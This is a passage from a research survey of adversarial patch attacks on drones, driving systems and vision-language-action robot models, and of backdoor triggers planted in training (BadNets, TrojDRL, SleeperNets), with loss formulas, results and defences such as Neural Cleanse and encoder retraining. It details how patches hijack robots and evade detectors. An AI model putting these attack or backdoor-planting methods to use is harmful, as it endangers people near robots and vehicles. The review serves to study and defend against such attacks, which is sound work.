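Some newer driving systems use a multimodal language model to interpret the scene and plan a route. *PhysPatch* (2025) attacks these systems by using such a model to find places in a street scene where someone could physically attach a patch, then adjusting the patch's shape to strengthen the attack. It reports higher success rates than earlier methods, a closer match to the intended meaning and better visual quality. Those measures concern the model's output and don't show how far a moving car would follow a wrong answer, the question Wang and colleagues asked about stop signs.

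### A drone that comes too close

Drones that follow a person show most clearly how a controller can turn a wrong reading into harm. Suppose a drone should stay 2 metres behind someone who is standing still, and flies towards them at the speed

v = k × (d_est − 2)

Here d_est is the distance the drone's software estimates, and k sets how strongly the drone reacts. If the estimate is correct, the drone stops at 2 metres. A negative speed means it backs away.

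Suppose a drone flies towards a person at a speed of k times the difference between its estimated distance and 2 metres. If a patch adds 1.5 metres to every estimate, the drone stops 0.5 metres from the person instead of 2 metres away. If the patch instead fixes the estimate at 4 metres, the speed stays at 2k and the drone never stops. With k = 0.5 per second, it flies at 1 metre per second and reaches a person 2 metres away in two seconds.

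A third patch might double every distance estimate. Starting 2 metres from the person, the drone would then stop at 1 metre, where the estimate is 2 metres. Fixing the estimate at 4 metres produces the same error at the start, but makes the drone hit the person. A test on still photographs taken from 2 metres would not reveal this difference, because the outcome depends on how the error changes as the drone approaches.

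### Patches carried by another drone

In *Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues (2023) proposed mounting a patch on a second drone so that the attacker could move it around in the target drone's view. They attacked PULP-Frontnet, a small network that estimates where a person is and which way they are facing from a 160 by 96 pixel greyscale image. A palm-sized drone can run the network and use its estimate to follow the person.

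The attacker chooses several false positions for the person and looks for one patch P, together with a placement Tₖ for each false position p̄ₖ, that minimises

L = average over images C of Σ over k of ‖ p̄ₖ − f(C with P placed at Tₖ) ‖

Here f is the network, and a placement consists of a size and a location in the image. The program computes gradients for both the placement and the pixels. This first study used only recorded images.

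The later study, on "kidnapping" drones, added more patches and real flights. When the attack had to produce up to ten false positions, three patches gave a clearly lower error than one, but five were only slightly better than three. An attacking drone can carry a different patch on each side and turn to show the one it needs. Its software continually predicts where each combination of patch and placement would send the victim and picks the one that would bring the victim closest to the attacker's chosen path. The attacking drone then flies to the matching position. Being able to switch and move the patches gives the attacker back some of the control lost by using fixed printed patterns.

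In the flights, the attacker carried two patches and tried to move the victim along a smooth curve that extended no more than half a metre to either side of its midpoint. Hanfeld and colleagues measured the victim's average distance from that curve.

| Who was present | Average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

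The victim was only 10 centimetres closer to the path when it had nobody but the attacker to follow than when it was following a person without an attack. The distances varied by more than 20 centimetres within each test. A drone hovering at the midpoint would have stayed within half a metre of the path. The lowest figure is no better evidence, because the person distracted the victim in the second half of that flight and happened to walk where the attacker wanted the victim to go. Drag from the patches also kept the attacking drone slow.

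The flights suggest that a flying patch can draw a drone away from the person it is following, at least for a time, but they fall well short of the "full control" that both papers describe as the attacker's aim.

### An umbrella that pulls a drone in

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, put the pattern on an umbrella, which the person being followed opens and points at the drone. The drones in their study use a tracker that starts from a picture of the person and draws a box around them in each new frame. The controller keeps the box at its original size by moving the drone forward when the box shrinks and back when it grows. If the pattern makes the tracker draw a small box inside the umbrella, the drone flies forward.

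Xie and colleagues derived where it should stop. Suppose the drone starts at distance d₀, the umbrella is λ times as long as the person's box, and the false box is r times as long as the umbrella. The drone advances until the false box looks as long as the person did at the start, which happens at

d = λ × r × d₀

If the umbrella is as long as the person and the false box is half that length, a drone that starts at 12 metres stops at 6. The paper elsewhere defines r as a ratio of areas, and with that definition the formula exaggerates the effect. A box with half the umbrella's area is 71% as long, so the drone would stop at about 8.5 metres.

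If r is constant, the drone stops short of the umbrella, as in the example of the doubled estimate, so r has to keep falling to draw it all the way in. The team therefore simulated the umbrella at progressively shorter distances and set a smaller target box for each. A camera records finer detail as it gets closer, so the pattern can contain small targets within larger ones. The program also varied the viewing angle, rotation, light and colour, much as in EOT. When the team photographed the printed umbrellas, the false box shrank relative to the umbrella as the camera approached. Its relative size hardly changed with a pattern made without the shrinking target boxes.

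In software tests, Xie's team counted the attack as successful in a frame if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella and covered less than a set share of it, and the tracker's confidence was high enough. They averaged the results over many settings of those limits. Against four trackers, the progressive pattern scored 53.6% and the simpler one 33.9%. An umbrella printed with a photograph of the person being followed scored 36.0%. When both the person and the place were new, the progressive pattern scored 34.0% and the photographs 12.6%.

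The team then tested printed umbrellas against a drone they had built, running trackers whose weights they knew. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and moving forward until the box had regained its original size. The team reports that the drone came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but this means little because some trials started closer than that. The collision results are more useful: progressive patterns brought the drone within half a metre every time, for both trackers on which the team tried them, while patterns without the progressive step never did. This is what the formula predicts, although carrying the drone by hand leaves out its speed, its momentum and any reaction by its safety software.

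Software could in principle detect these attacks. One published check, PercepGuard, raises an alarm if the shape and movement of the box do not fit a pedestrian. It raised the alarm for 60.7% of attacks with the basic pattern, but for only 2.8% when the pattern was also optimised to produce a box with human proportions. Another check, VOGUES, compares the tracker's output with a separate person detector and an estimate of the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8% for the basic attack to 52.4% for the adapted one. A plain umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, more often than the adapted attack did.

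Finally, the team flew three commercial drones ten times each, without any knowledge of their software. The table shows how often each drone came within a given distance of the person.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

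Unlike the flights of Hanfeld's team, these produced large movements in consumer drones. On the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella while the drone descended towards the person. The researchers who ran these flights reported the weakness to the manufacturers before publishing. With only ten flights, however, the observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

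The only umbrella that worked had a non-progressive pattern, computed for a tracker called MixFormer, that looks like a small standing person. In the software tests, this pattern also transferred best to other trackers, with an average score of 18.2%. Progressive patterns averaged 4.0% on trackers they were not made for. So the progressive method, which brought the drone in furthest when the team knew the tracker, was of little use when they did not.

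The other umbrellas failed, so hiding behind a colourful umbrella is not enough to fool these drones. But the successful pattern might work simply because it shows the tracker a smaller person. The commercial flights included no umbrella with an ordinary picture of a small person, which would have been a control like Brown's toaster picture, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed.

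## Patches against robots run by vision-language-action models

The drones that followed a person used a neural network to find the person and ordinary control software to steer. A vision-language-action (VLA) model does both jobs in one network. It takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "pick up the blue cube", and outputs the robot's next movement. The patches in this section contain no readable commands, unlike the signs Burbano's team used, and the attacker does not tamper with the model's training.

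### From image to movement

Most of the experiments attack OpenVLA, an open model from 2024. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write its calculation in four stages:

action = f_act( f_llm( f_prj( f_v(x) ), tok(c) ) )

Here x is the image and c is the instruction. The vision encoder, f_v, divides the image into small square tiles and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers describing its content. The projector, f_prj, converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, f_llm, processes them together with tok(c), the instruction split into words and parts of words. The last stage, f_act, turns the result into seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it.

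OpenVLA picks each movement and rotation value from 256 evenly spaced options, much as a classifier picks a label. Neighbouring options differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that shifts the choice by one hardly affects the robot.

A patch enters through the camera and its effects pass through all four stages. Attackers can design the patch to change the output of a particular stage. To target the final action, they need gradients through the whole model. Targeting the encoder's vectors requires only the encoder, and the patch may also work on other models with similar encoders. Attackers can also target the language model's attention, the weights that set how much each tile contributes to the processing of each word.

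### Failures without any patch

Nearly all the results come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm carries out written instructions. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, and the tasks in Long take the most steps. Researchers typically run each task 50 times. The failure rate is the share of runs in which the robot does not complete the task within a set number of steps.

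Robots also fail when nobody attacks them. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), the first patch study on VLA models, reports that with no patch in view, OpenVLA failed in 15.3% of runs on Spatial, 11.6% on Object, 20.8% on Goal and 46.3% on Long. OpenVLA would therefore fail in about 46% of runs on Long even if a patch had no effect.

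### Attacking the final action

Taowen Wang's team started from the problem of neighbouring steps. An ordinary untargeted attack only makes the correct step less probable, so it may produce a nearly correct movement. Their Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) instead pushes each chosen value towards the end of its range furthest from the correct one:

minimise Σ over i of (softᵢ − farᵢ)²

The sum runs over the parts of the action under attack. For each part, far is the end of the range farther from the correct value, and soft is the average of all the steps, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Suppose the correct value is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes far 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.9, soft is 0.54 and the loss is 0.21. Moving all the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.01, while moving it all to a step next to 0.3 raises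 the loss.

The team also tried UPA, an attack on the direction of movement, and TMA, a targeted attack that set chosen parts of the action to zero. Each patch measured 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. They computed the patches on the version of OpenVLA trained for the Long suite and tested them on the versions for all four suites.

When UADA attacked the three movement values, the robot failed in every run, but the ordinary untargeted attack was almost as effective, causing failures in 99.5% of runs. The attacks differed more in the size of the errors they caused, which averaged 17.9% of the largest possible error for UADA and 11.4% for the ordinary attack. When TMA blocked only rotation about one axis, the failure rate was much lower, at 67.6%, probably because many tasks do not need that rotation.

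### Attacking the encoder

UADA depends on the way OpenVLA represents actions, which only some other VLA models share. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore aimed at an earlier stage. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) needs access only to the encoders, and one of its aims is to break the match between the image and the instruction. For N tiles and M word tokens, it maximises

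(1/NM) × Σ over tiles i and tokens j of | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(pᵢ′, wⱼ) |

Here pᵢ is a tile's vector without the patch, pᵢ′ is its vector with the patch in the image, and wⱼ is a token's vector. Cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the cosine between the tile showing a bowl and the word "bowl" is 0.6 and the patch lowers it to 0.1, the pair adds 0.5 to the sum.

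EDPA's other aim is to make each tile's vector differ from its clean version, whatever the instruction. The main experiments gave this aim a weight of 0.8, and breaking the match with the text a weight of 0.2. On OpenVLA, the attack worked with any mixture of the two. On π0, a VLA model of a different design, the attack grew stronger as changing the image vectors got more weight. Breaking the match with the text was therefore not essential.

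Lu and colleagues wanted one patch that would work on models to which the attacker has no access. They compared the image vectors of OpenVLA with those of a target model and found that a linear map from one to the other explained about 65% of the variation. They argue that if this map holds up to an error of at most ε when a patch is added, then

change in the target's vector ≥ σ × change in OpenVLA's vector − ε

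where σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any vector. If σ is 0.5, ε is 2 and the patch moves OpenVLA's vector by 10, the target's vector must move by at least 3. The attacker should therefore change OpenVLA's vectors as much as possible.

The paper gives no values for σ or ε. It reports that the best-matched directions in the two models correspond almost perfectly, but σ depends on the worst-matched direction. Even a large change in the vectors does not guarantee that the robot will fail.

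Lu's team added three more elements. While computing the patch, their program also made faint changes to each image that counteracted the patch, so the patch had to work despite them. A term in the loss shifted the model's attention from the instruction to the patch. The third element made the patch's vectors resemble those of phrases such as "pick up" and "left", but not those of the current instruction.

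The team then removed one element at a time and tested the patch on OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning. The full method gave a failure rate of 38.5%. Removing any one of the three additions lowered the rate only to between 36.5% and 37.8%, a difference that could easily be chance with 400 runs per average. Removing the terms that change the image vectors lowered it to 14.3%, so the shared image features account for most of the transfer.

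### Imitating the robot's arm

Many of the patches in the 2024 study looked like the joints of a robot arm, although the loss had no term for arms. Taowen Wang's team suggested that the models had trained on too few kinds of robot and too few camera positions. Xu and colleagues, whose patches also resembled arms, suspected that the vision encoder had overfitted to the arm, which appears in almost every training image.

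*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. To plan a movement, the model must first locate the robot's arm. If it mistakes a patch for the arm, it plans from the wrong starting point and every later movement is wrong.

One control was an ordinary picture of a robot arm, much like Brown's picture of a toaster. On OpenVLA, the picture raised the average failure rate from 26% to 50%, compared with 32% for random noise. On UniVLA, which represents actions differently, it raised the rate only from 5% to 10%. On CronusVLA, which uses several successive frames, the rate was 10% with the arm picture, 10% with noise and 8% with neither. The results support the explanation for OpenVLA but hardly show that all VLA models share the weakness.

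Fu's attack changes the image vectors most in the areas where the encoder's attention is highest, which usually include the real arm. It also makes the patch's own vectors resemble those of an arm, by matching them alternately to words such as "claw" and to the average vector of the real arm in a clean image. Without the first part, the attack lost nearly all its effect on UniVLA, so making the patch resemble an arm was not enough while the real arm still stood out.

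### Seeing less and choosing more

The attacks so far use large collections of recorded robot runs. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker sees only the first frames of the run under attack. The attack places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest. It then adjusts the pattern to move the model's attention for each noun in the instruction away from the object it names, and to bend the gripper's path. The patch stays fixed for the rest of the run.

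The attack succeeded in 81% of cases on OpenVLA, averaged over the four suites, when it used only the first 40 frames of runs that could last 220 to 520 steps. It succeeded in 59% with only ten frames, while UADA succeeded in 56% with the same 40 frames. The attacker still needs information from inside the model and would have to compute and place the patch while the robot is working. The attack is more plausible against a robot that repeats the same task.

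An attack that only makes a robot fail also gives the attacker little control over what the robot does instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents DURA, a targeted attack that steers the robot towards a chosen action whenever the patch is visible. DURA starts from normal-looking pictures and uses a diffusion model to keep the patch looking natural. In its black-box version, the attacker submits images and instructions and sees only the actions the robot's model predicts, which is far less access than UADA requires. Steering the robot towards a chosen action does not guarantee the outcome the attacker wants, because each movement changes the next image.

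*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) presents an object-associated patch. The attacker chooses the victim object by where they place the patch, and the same pattern can disrupt the handling of different objects without being wrapped around them. The researchers optimised it across tasks that need different movements and modelled how it would look from two camera views. They report strong effects and black-box transfer in closed-loop tests on four task suites and five robot policies.

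### Comparing the results

The table gives failure rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites, except in the two rows for real arms. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack | Tested on | Attacker's access | Setting | No patch | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | OpenVLA | Full, to one of four versions | Simulation | 24% | 28% | 100% |
| UADA | Robot arm | – | Real, 100 runs | – | – | over 43% |
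| EDPA | OpenVLA | Encoders | Simulation | 25% | 47% | 100% |
| EDPA | OpenVLA-OFT | Encoders | Simulation | 3% | 14% | 65% |
| EDPA | π0 | Encoders | Simulation | 15% | 19% | 46% |
| EDPA | OpenVLA-OFT | Base model only | Simulation | 3% | 14% | 30% |
| EDPA | π0 | Base model only | Simulation | 15% | 19% | 24% |
| Lu's universal patch | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | OpenVLA only | Simulation | 2% | – | 94% |
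| Lu's universal patch | π0 | OpenVLA only | Simulation | 8% | – | 14% |
| Lu's universal patch | Robot arm | Black-box | Real, 3 tasks | – | – | 100% |
| VLA-Hijack | OpenVLA | Full, to one of four versions | Simulation | 26% | 32% | 100% |
| VLA-Hijack | UniVLA | OpenVLA only | Simulation | 5% | 7% | 74% |
| VLA-Hijack | CronusVLA | OpenVLA only | Simulation | 8% | 10% | 21% |
| Partially observable | OpenVLA | Model information, 40 frames | Simulation | – | – | 81% |

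Rows from the same paper and the same model can be compared directly. Across papers, OpenVLA failed 24% to 26% of the time without a patch, but its failure rate with a random-noise patch ranged from 28% to 47%. The noise patches were about the same size, so placement may explain the difference. Taowen Wang's team chose positions that hid neither the objects nor the robot, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes have covered important objects. UADA and EDPA both made OpenVLA fail every time, which was 72 percentage points above the noise control for UADA and 53 above it for EDPA.

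The results for π0 cannot show whether EDPA or Lu's patch is stronger, because EDPA's 46% came from an attacker with access to π0's encoders and the two studies measured different failure rates without a patch. The 81% for the partially observable attack is even harder to compare, because the attack success rate in that experiment cannot be read as an ordinary failure rate. In the same experiment, UADA limited to ten frames succeeded in only 12% of cases on Long, although in the other studies OpenVLA fails there in at least 45% of runs without any patch.

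Patches transfer well between related models and mostly poorly between unrelated ones. OpenVLA-OFT is built on OpenVLA, so Lu's 94% shows that a patch can still work after further training of the same model. On π0, the same patch caused only six more failures per hundred runs than no patch. Fu and colleagues report an average of 62% on eleven models they did not use to make their patch, but three of these were other versions of OpenVLA. On the other eight, which were UniVLA and CronusVLA models, the average was 47%, and individual results ranged from 12% to 100%.

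Results for the same attack can also differ widely between research teams. In the 2024 study, a UADA patch computed from recordings of real robots made OpenVLA fail in every simulated run. When Fu's team repeated this, the average failure rate was 36%, only four percentage points higher than with random noise. The papers do not explain the gap, which might come from differences in the optimisation or the patch's position.

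### Hardening the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues also tested a defence, which retrains only the vision encoder. Let E₀ be the original encoder, E the retrained one, v a clean image and v′ the same image with a patch. The training solves

minimise over E: ½‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½‖E(v′) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term keeps the encoder's output for clean images unchanged, so the rest of the model needs no retraining. The second makes the output for a patched image match the original output for the clean one. Training uses every intermediate patch from a running EDPA attack and restarts the attack from random noise every 1,000 steps, which exposes the encoder to many different patterns.

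The next table shows OpenVLA's average failure rate before and after retraining.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |

The defence almost eliminated the effect of random noise and helped against two attacks that were not used in training. But the robot still failed in most runs under every attack, including 91% of EDPA runs on Long. Without a patch, the defence raised failures by 1.5 points on average, with a rise of 5.3 points on Object and a fall of 4.1 on Goal.

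The paper does not say whether the team recomputed the patches against the retrained encoder. If not, an adaptive attack might be even more effective. Taowen Wang's team had earlier tested its patches against four existing defences, including JPEG compression, and the patches got past most of them.

Using more cameras may also help. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which use a wrist camera as well as a fixed one, resisted EDPA better than OpenVLA, which uses only a fixed camera. The models differ in many other ways, so the cameras may not be the reason.

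### From the simulator to a real arm

The LIBERO tests run in a closed loop, so the failure rates include both accumulated errors and successful recoveries. The patch is less realistic, because software pastes it into the finished image without printing errors or shadows. With a single fixed camera, this is a reasonable stand-in for a sticker on a table, since a real sticker would also stay in the same part of the image. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so the sticker's position and shape in the image would change. Xu's team avoided this problem by giving each camera its own patch, so their results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are weak evidence about a single printed sticker. *One Patch, Many Policies* addresses this gap by modelling two cameras.

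Some papers use the word "physical" for patches computed from recordings of real robots but tested in the simulator. These tests show whether a patch still works in scenes that look different from the recordings, but not whether it works when printed. In Lu and colleagues' tests on the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT, a patch of this kind made 60% of runs fail, compared with 94% for a patch computed from simulated recordings.

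Taowen Wang's team tested UADA on an industrial arm with one fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the attack succeeded slightly more than 43% of the time. The paper gives no failure rate without the patch. If the real arm failed without it as often as the simulated one did, in about 24% of runs, the patch would account for about 20 of the 43 failures.

Lu's team ran three tasks three times each with the patch in view, and every run failed, even when they moved the patch. Nine failures in nine runs would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 66%. The paper shows the robot working without the patch but does not report how often it failed in that condition. Lu's team nevertheless expect real robots to be harder to attack, because slack in the arm's mechanics and software that smooths its path can absorb part of the error. Xiaofei Wang's team report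 that their partially observable attack reduced task success on real robots.

A failure rate is a poor measure of danger, because an arm that stops moving until time runs out counts the same as one that swings into a person. Taowen Wang's team saw the real arm move erratically during successful attacks and considered this a serious risk to people nearby, but did not report how many runs ended in a collision.

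## Triggers planted in training that take the form of a patch

Brown's sticker and the attacks on robot arms exploit models that their makers trained honestly. An attacker who can interfere with training can instead plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input pattern, called the trigger, activates it. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give the example of a model that identifies any face as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture.

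Even when the trigger looks just like a patch, the two kinds of attack differ in what the attacker computes. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ, and x ⊕ p for the image x with the pattern p pasted in. A patch attacker takes the weights as given and searches for the pattern:

minimise over p: E [ L( f(x ⊕ p; θ), target ) ]

An attacker planting a backdoor can take the pattern as given and search for the weights:

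minimise over θ: E [ L( f(x; θ), correct label ) ] + λ E [ L( f(x ⊕ p; θ), target ) ]

The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary pictures, the second trains it to respond to the trigger, and λ sets the balance between them. Some attackers adjust the pattern as well as the weights.

A network can often satisfy both terms because the trigger uses a part of the input that ordinary pictures don't use. Suppose a digit classifier's score for "5" includes the bottom right pixel's value multiplied by a weight, and that pixel is black (0) in every ordinary picture. The weight can be 0 or 20 without changing the score of any ordinary picture, so no test on ordinary pictures would reveal it. But if the attacker sets the pixel to 1, a weight of 20 adds 20 to the score for "5".

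| | Adversarial patch | Backdoor with a patch as its trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The model | Often the pattern |
| What the attacker computes | The pattern | The model's weights |
| Access beforehand | The model, its outputs or a similar model | The training data, rewards or procedure, or the finished weights |
| Access at the scene | A place in the camera's view | A place in the camera's view |
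| Size of the pattern | Usually several per cent of the image | As little as one pixel in digital tests |
| Behaviour on clean input | Unchanged | Close to that of an honest model, if the attack goes well |
| Effect on other models | Sometimes transfers | Can pass to models built on the altered weights |

### A yellow note on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads one already trained. The user accepts the network if it does well on test pictures that the trainer has never seen. An attacker who trains the network therefore has to keep its accuracy on ordinary pictures high.

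The first trigger in the BadNets paper was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. The attack added copies of some training pictures with the pixel switched on and the label changed, and it was tested on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. With the pixel on, the networks gave the attacker's label at least 99.9% of the time.

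The second experiment used Faster R-CNN, trained to find United States road signs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Each trigger was about the size of a sticky note and was meant to make the detector classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
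| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. This drop is not visible in the averages, but a user who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give any sign with the yellow square a random wrong label. As a control, which many patch studies lack, they showed the same yellow squares to the network trained without the backdoor. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the square alone did some harm. The backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, and nearly all of that drop must come from the training.

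Finally, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign "speed limit" with 95% confidence. A single photograph doesn't show whether the trigger works from other distances and angles. But the trigger was an ordinary Post-it note, whereas Eykholt's team had to compute where their stickers should go and what they should look like.

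A backdoor can also survive some retraining. The team took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, as someone adapting a downloaded model might. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. The figures were 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained the same way from one without a backdoor. An attacker could strengthen the surviving backdoor by first multiplying the input weights of neurons that responded only to the trigger. When the team multiplied them by 20, accuracy after retraining fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger, but also to 68.3% on clean signs.

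### What trigger designers took from patch research

Gu and colleagues published their paper in August 2017, four months before Brown's team presented the toaster sticker, so they did not take the idea of a patch-shaped trigger from it. They did know of the road-sign stickers by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues. In a footnote, they point out that those stickers needed a pattern that fools a network with no backdoor, whereas someone planting a backdoor can choose any trigger, including a less noticeable one.

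The mask formula has a similar history. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) pastes its trigger into an image with the same arithmetic that describes a patch, but credits the formula to *Neural Cleanse* and does not cite Brown. *TrojDRL* was an early attack on reinforcement learning, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), a study of defences, traces the patch triggers in that field to backdoors in image classifiers. The formula only describes covering one thing with another, so two groups could easily write it down independently.

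Optimised triggers resemble adversarial patches more closely. According to Wang's slides on *Neural Cleanse*, the attacker in *BadNets* simply picks a trigger, while the attacker in a second method, the Trojan attack, computes one that makes chosen neurons respond as strongly as possible. Training then has a stronger signal to connect to the target label. A patch attacker also searches for pixels that excite part of a network, in a very similar way, but the Trojan attack must then train the network to connect the trigger to the target label.

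The third shared tool is random physical variation during training. *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) varies the brightness, contrast and sharpness of a printable trigger, much as EOT does for patches, but it cites no paper on adversarial patches. The technique may have come from general practice in image recognition, where random changes to training pictures are routine. On this evidence the two fields share methods, but it is hard to show that one took them from the other.

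### Finding a patch that nobody planted

*Neural Cleanse* is a method for detecting backdoors, and it works by making patches. For each label t, the program looks for a small pattern Δ and mask m that turn pictures of every other class into t:

minimise over m and Δ: E [ L( f( (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ ), t ) ] + λ × (size of m)

This is the problem of computing a universal targeted patch, except that the last term makes the program shrink the patch as far as it can. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the rest, the program reports a possible backdoor. For example, if nine labels of a digit classifier need masks of 80 to 120 pixels and the label "5" needs only 4, somebody has probably planted a backdoor that makes the network output "5".

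But the search also returns a pattern for every label of a network with no planted trigger, since such networks are vulnerable to patches too. It flags a network when one of the masks is unusually small, and some labels may be easier to imitate even in a clean network. Karmon's small patches, for example, imitated a baseball far better than a volcano, so a defender who ran the search on that network could plausibly get a false alarm for the baseball label.

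Kiourti and colleagues ran the method's search on two backdoored policies trained to play the Atari game Breakout. The search found a pattern close to the real trigger in the policy whose trigger caused one particular action. In the other policy, the trigger caused random actions, and the search missed it, returning instead four different patterns that nobody had planted, one for each action in the game. The team had expected this because the method relies on a trigger leading to one output.

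A weakness is a backdoor only if someone planted it. A search for triggers measures how the network behaves now, so it cannot show whether a weakness was planted. This matters a great deal to someone deciding whether a supplier acted in bad faith, but it may not matter much to a user deciding whether to install the network, because a tiny pattern that reliably produces "speed limit" is dangerous whatever its origin.

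### A patch that waits for a sound

The word "trigger" is also used in work that plants nothing in the model. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) designed a printed patch to affect only one chosen car, because a patch that fools every passing vehicle is likely to be found. The patch is meant to have no effect until a sound signal disturbs the motion sensors in the target car's camera. The image stabiliser then corrects for movement that is not happening, which blurs the picture, and the network misreads the blurred patch.

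The computation needs one loss for each situation:

minimise over p: E [ L_pos + λ L_neg ] + α L_TV + β L_content

L_pos is low when the patch fools the network under the intended blur. L_neg is low when the patch has no effect in a sharp picture or under other kinds of blur, such as those from a bumpy road. L_TV keeps the pattern smooth, and L_content makes it resemble an ordinary picture. The average runs over scenes, positions and viewing conditions, as in EOT.

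In outdoor driving tests, the best success rates over 150 consecutive frames were 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for creating one. Consecutive frames are not separate trials, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on another day. The attacker has to know a similar recognition model, get the same type of camera, and aim sound at the car.

*TPatch* is an adversarial patch by the definitions used here, because it leaves the model's trained weights unchanged, but it behaves much like a backdoor. A defender who tests the patch in ordinary conditions will find it harmless, just as a user who tests a backdoored network on ordinary pictures will find it accurate.

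### Rewarding the wrong action

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no correct labels for an attacker to falsify, so the attacker has to alter what it experiences. In *TrojDRL*, the trigger was a 3-by-3 square of a single shade in the top left corner of the latest frame of a video game. The attack works through a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the total reward expected from that state on average. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

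Kiourti and colleagues set the reward to +1 when the policy took their target action in a frame with the trigger and to −1 when it took any other action. Both values are necessary. If the policy takes the target action in half of these frames, the average reward is 0, so, ignoring later rewards, the target action has an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If every action earned +1, the average would be 1 and no action would have an advantage. They did reward every action with +1 in their untargeted attack, where they made the policy act at random whenever the trigger appeared.

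They tested two attackers. The weaker one changed only the frames and rewards, as someone who supplies a tampered training environment could. The stronger one also chose the policy's actions in frames containing the trigger, as a company hired to do the training could.

Altering 20,000 of 80 million frames (0.025%) was enough for the targeted attack, while the untargeted attack needed more. Across six games, policies trained under the targeted attack chose the attacker's action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The next table shows the average number of frames before the policy lost a life in Breakout.

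| Policy | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 723 | 613 |
| Targeted, stronger attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted, weaker attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted | 20 | 741 |

The ball is hit about every 20 frames, so the backdoored policies usually missed the first or second ball they had to return. The honest policy kept playing regardless of the square. The differences in the last column are probably noise, since the number of frames varied by several hundred between runs.

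### Choosing the moment

Later attacks try to make each change more effective. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, BadRL ranks the training states by how strongly they influence the policy and inserts the trigger only into the most important ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *TooBadRL* that BadRL also uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, to help select which parts of the observation to alter.

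In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker waits for an episode to finish, sees everything that happened in it, and then decides which steps and rewards to alter before the policy learns from them. Earlier attackers changed rewards to fixed values while the episode was still running.

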